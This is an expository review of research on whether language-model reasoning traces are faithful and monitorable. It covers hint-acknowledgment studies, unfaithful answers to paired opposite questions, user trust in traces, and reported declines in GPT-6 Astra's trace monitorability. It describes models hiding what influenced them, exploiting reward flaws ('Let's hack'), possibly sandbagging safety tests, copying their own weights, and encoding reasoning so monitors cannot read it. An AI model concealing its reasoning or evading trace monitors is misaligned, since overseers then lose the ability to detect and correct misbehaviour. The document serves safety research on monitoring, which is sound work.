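Hiding the question when the model answers prevents it from ignoring the trace. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained models this way in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*. The model reads a question, writes a short trace, and then answers with only the trace in its context. "Markovian" means that the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the trace.

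In the formula, this replaces π(y* | x, c) with π(y* | c). A general cue such as "I will work carefully" no longer earns much reward because it doesn't identify the problem, so the trace has to contain something specific to that problem.

Viteri and colleagues compared this with otherwise similar training in which the question stayed visible. These are the results in accuracy, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B:

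| Test | Before training | Question visible | Question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, with most of the loss on MMLU, so most of the benefit of these traces was available from the text itself. The change was clearest in the sums. Before training, the model listed the numbers and gave a wrong total. Afterwards it kept a running total, as in 6 + 89 = 95 and then 95 + 38 = 133, which is a simple form of decomposition.

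The experiment also tested the two parts of the gradient separately. Removing the part that improves the answer given the trace lowered accuracy on the sums from 98.0% to 81.0%, but raised it on GSM8K from 57.1% to 62.2%. Training a model to use a trace as well as to write one can evidently help, but not on every task.

When Viteri and colleagues corrupted the traces, models trained with the question hidden usually lost more accuracy than those trained with it visible. The extra loss was 25.0 points on ARC, 11.2 on SVAMP and 5.3 on GSM8K. It was slightly negative on the sums, because both kinds of model already depended on almost every digit. Traces that Llama learned to write for GSM8K also made the right answers more probable for Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and even the much older and smaller GPT-2. The traces would not have transferred so well if they had been in a code that only Llama could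 use.

Even when a model can answer from the trace alone, the trace may not contain the hard part of the work. It might restate the question and add a helpful phrase, and the model then answers in one pass. It might also contain only the answer, if the model found it while reading the question. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, and it would be enough to produce the ARC scores in the table, since the model may already know many of those answers. It is much less likely to explain the results on the sums, which the model almost never got right until it began to write the running totals.

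## Whether a trace can be trusted as a record of the work

Training on final answers can reward a false trace as readily as a true one, which is a problem for anyone who reads traces to check a model. Developers such as OpenAI run automated monitors that read traces and flag signs of misbehavior, such as a plan to cheat on a test, and users read traces to decide whether to believe an answer. How much developers and users can learn from a trace depends partly on why it helps the model.

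### Work that has to pass through the text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that a model can do some tasks only if it writes out intermediate steps. The number of layers is fixed, so if a computation has more dependent steps than one pass can perform, part of it has to go through the trace.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" distinguishes between the necessity to think out loud, when a model can't do a task without writing out its reasoning, and the propensity to do so even when it could manage without. According to the paper, many of the most serious harms, such as a model copying its own weights to another computer unnoticed, would probably take long planning, so a monitor would have written reasoning to check.

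This argument applies the decomposition account to safety. On the self-elicitation account, the words of a trace need not describe the work; they only have to make the right answer more likely. A monitor might still learn from such a trace. Korbak and colleagues report that models exploiting flaws in their training have written "Let's hack", which reveals the plan even if the words work only as a cue. But the monitor would be relying on a habit that further training could remove.

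The necessity argument has a gap, because work can pass through text that nobody can read. A model could write "red" in place of 340 and "blue" in place of 68, and later passes could still add the two numbers. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that humans can understand traces by default, because pretraining teaches models to use words much as people do. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore scores legibility (roughly, how easy a trace is to follow) separately from coverage (how much of the reasoning the trace contains).

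The argument also applies to very little of a long trace. Suppose a task needs 1,000 dependent steps and a network with 60 layers can do one step per layer. Sixteen written tokens could be enough, because writing them and then a one-token answer takes 17 passes through the network, and 60 × 17 = 1,020. If the trace runs to several thousand tokens, the argument doesn't apply to the rest.

### Influences that models do not mention

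To find out what traces leave out, researchers add an influence to the question and check whether the model mentions it. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by putting the correct option in the same position throughout multiple-choice prompts. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

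Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to exam questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward acknowledged the hints less than 2% of the time.

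Young ran a similar test on 12 open models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each kind of hint. The hints always favored a wrong option. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each trace openly depended on the hint.

| Hint | Answers it changed, out of 5,976 | Share acknowledged in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
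| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A tag labeled as the answer key names this option | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to R1 and a broader standard for acknowledgment. The rate also depends on the judging method. Counting any mention of the professor gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, so models apparently often named the professor but gave other reasons for the answer.

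Some of the missing acknowledgments may not be omissions, because an answer can change by chance when the wording of the prompt changes. Young also moved the wrong option to the top of the list without adding any text, and about 3% of answers switched to it. If chance produced switches at that rate in every condition, it would account for more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row.

Traces still contain far more evidence of what influenced a model than final answers do. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which these models followed a misleading hint. Someone reading only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of them. In 11.8% of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in neither the trace nor the answer.

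### The same answer to opposite questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unmentioned influences without adding any hints. They asked 15 models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, but it also answered no to the second in 126 of 200. In one of those 126 traces, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, an objection it did not raise in its trace for the first question.

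The full test had 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten answers to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 points and the errors followed the model's general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for R1, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning trace on, or 1.84% with it off.

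The models often changed the facts between the two questions, for example by giving different release dates for the same film. Arcuschin and colleagues think that the model first favours an answer and then writes reasons for it. Probes detected part of this preference inside the network before the trace began. But the researchers concede that the wording of a question might instead lead the model to recall different facts, which then determine the answer, with no conclusion fixed in advance.

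They also found that models sometimes reached correct answers to hard math problems using an illogical step. The models didn't flag the step in the trace but classified it as illogical when asked about it separately.

### What an omission shows about the written steps

Barez and colleagues require a faithful trace to be sound, causally relevant and complete. Tests with hints mostly measure completeness, while changing a digit in a multiplication, as Zhu and colleagues did, measures causal relevance. A trace can be causally relevant without being complete. For example, a bias towards answering yes may lead a model to write the wrong year for a film, but the model may still compare the written years to get its answer. The trace then includes a step the model really used, but omits the bias that caused the wrong year.

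A hint can also influence the answer through the steps in the trace. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that the hint subtly biases these steps and that the bias builds up over the trace. Suppose a model weighs five considerations for and against option C and goes with the majority. Without a hint, each has a 50% chance of favoring C, so the model chooses C half the time. If the hint raises each chance to 60%, the model chooses C about 68% of the time. Every consideration in the trace counts towards the answer, but the hint that biased them doesn't appear there.

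In other cases, the model does seem to make little use of the steps it writes. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem whose prompt suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of the network showed that the derivation had little effect on the answer. Such a trace could still be accurate, since Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning can be faithful even when a model writes it after reaching its conclusion.

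These tests can't distinguish between the two accounts, because both self-elicitation and decomposition allow omissions from the trace. Decomposition requires only that the trace contain the values later steps need. A model can also copy a suggested answer or lean towards yes without a long computation, so the tests provide little evidence about tasks where the model has to write its steps.

### Two views of monitoring

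Korbak and colleagues accept that traces are incomplete, but think monitoring them can still catch misbehavior that would otherwise go unnoticed. They don't know how much of monitoring's success so far comes from models needing to write out their reasoning, and how much from models tending to do so even when they don't need to. They warn that when a task doesn't require a trace, a harmless-looking one is not strong evidence that the model is safe.

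"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" warns that reading traces may not remain a reliable way to monitor models. Longer reinforcement learning could move traces away from ordinary language. Training that rewards a trace for looking acceptable could make it a worse guide to the model's decisions, and new architectures could let models reason at length without writing. The paper therefore asks developers to measure how well their models' traces can be monitored, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

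Barez and colleagues object to treating a trace as a sufficient explanation. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain-of-thought present it as a way to interpret a model, including 16 of 42 papers on medicine and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. They want researchers to test such explanations with experiments on the text or the network. Their position is compatible with using traces as one safeguard among several, and Yoshua Bengio is an author of both papers.

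Kambhampati and colleagues disagree with Korbak and colleagues more directly. They argue that any readable meaning in a trace may be a coincidence, left over from the human explanations in the training data, and that safety-critical monitoring should not depend on it. They cite experiments by Bhambri and colleagues in which R1's long traces were the best training material for a smaller model but the hardest for people to interpret. They also note that DeepSeek's effort to make R1's traces more readable reduced the model's accuracy. They would rather let developers optimize traces for accuracy alone, even if the traces no longer look like language, and check the solutions instead of the traces.

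The evidence linking the words of a trace to the model's computation is more than circumstantial. In experiments by Kudo and colleagues, models read the values they had written and used them in the next step. But those were short arithmetic problems, and the results are far from enough to justify trusting an agent's account of its plans.

A monitor also can't learn everything by checking solutions. A program can show that a proof or a piece of code is wrong, but not whether a model did badly on a safety test by mistake or on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives this as a reason to examine traces as well as actions.

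### How traces affect users' trust

Kambhampati and colleagues also warn that a plausible trace can persuade people to accept a wrong answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this on five groups of 25 high school graduates. Each person judged R1's answers to eight difficult science and mathematics problems, half of which R1 had answered incorrectly, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

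| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted wrong answers about equally often with and without the trace, and the whole increase in acceptance came from right answers. The share of correct judgments rose from 53.8% to 60.4%, but even that improvement is uncertain because each figure in the table rests on only about 100 judgments. The table therefore doesn't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. Nor does it support Kambhampati and colleagues, who cite the study as showing that traces make people more likely to accept wrong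 answers.

The results from people who found the trace helpful give the warning better support. These people accepted 86.7% of the answers, including about 84% of the wrong ones (calculated from the published figures). But they rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

People were also poor judges of where an explanation came from. They said the trace helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 56.5% of cases, but they said the same of the one-sided argument in 83.0% of cases, even though a different model had written it afterwards.

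### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 3, 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor through its traces than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI measures this by having a second model answer questions about what Astra did, such as whether a hint changed its answer or whether it cheated on a coding task.

Most of the decline came from shorter traces that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs. Some traces were empty or nearly empty. Most of the gap closed when the two models' traces were longer and similar in length, but not in every test. On one set of health questions, information added to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, while the reasons in its traces looked independent of that information. But Astra's final answers to those questions cited the added information more often than its predecessor's did.

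OpenAI says that Astra seems to have less need, and less of a tendency, to put its reasoning into words. Without a trace, it can do many more tasks than earlier models, including some that require an immediate numerical answer. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the tasks it can manage this way may now be about ten times as long, measured by how long they take a human. The decomposition account would predict this, since a model that can do more within each pass has less to write down.

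The necessity argument has held up so far. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task requires inside ordinary, unrelated text. But the argument now applies to fewer tasks, and a change of architecture could reduce the number further. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which can do more steps in sequence before it writes anything. The safety experts it quoted were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the method until models' reasoning became completely opaque. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

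OpenAI still says that keeping models monitorable through their traces is a core goal of its research. It is also looking into alternatives, such as monitoring the network's internal values. It says that if later models decline in the same way, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehavior.
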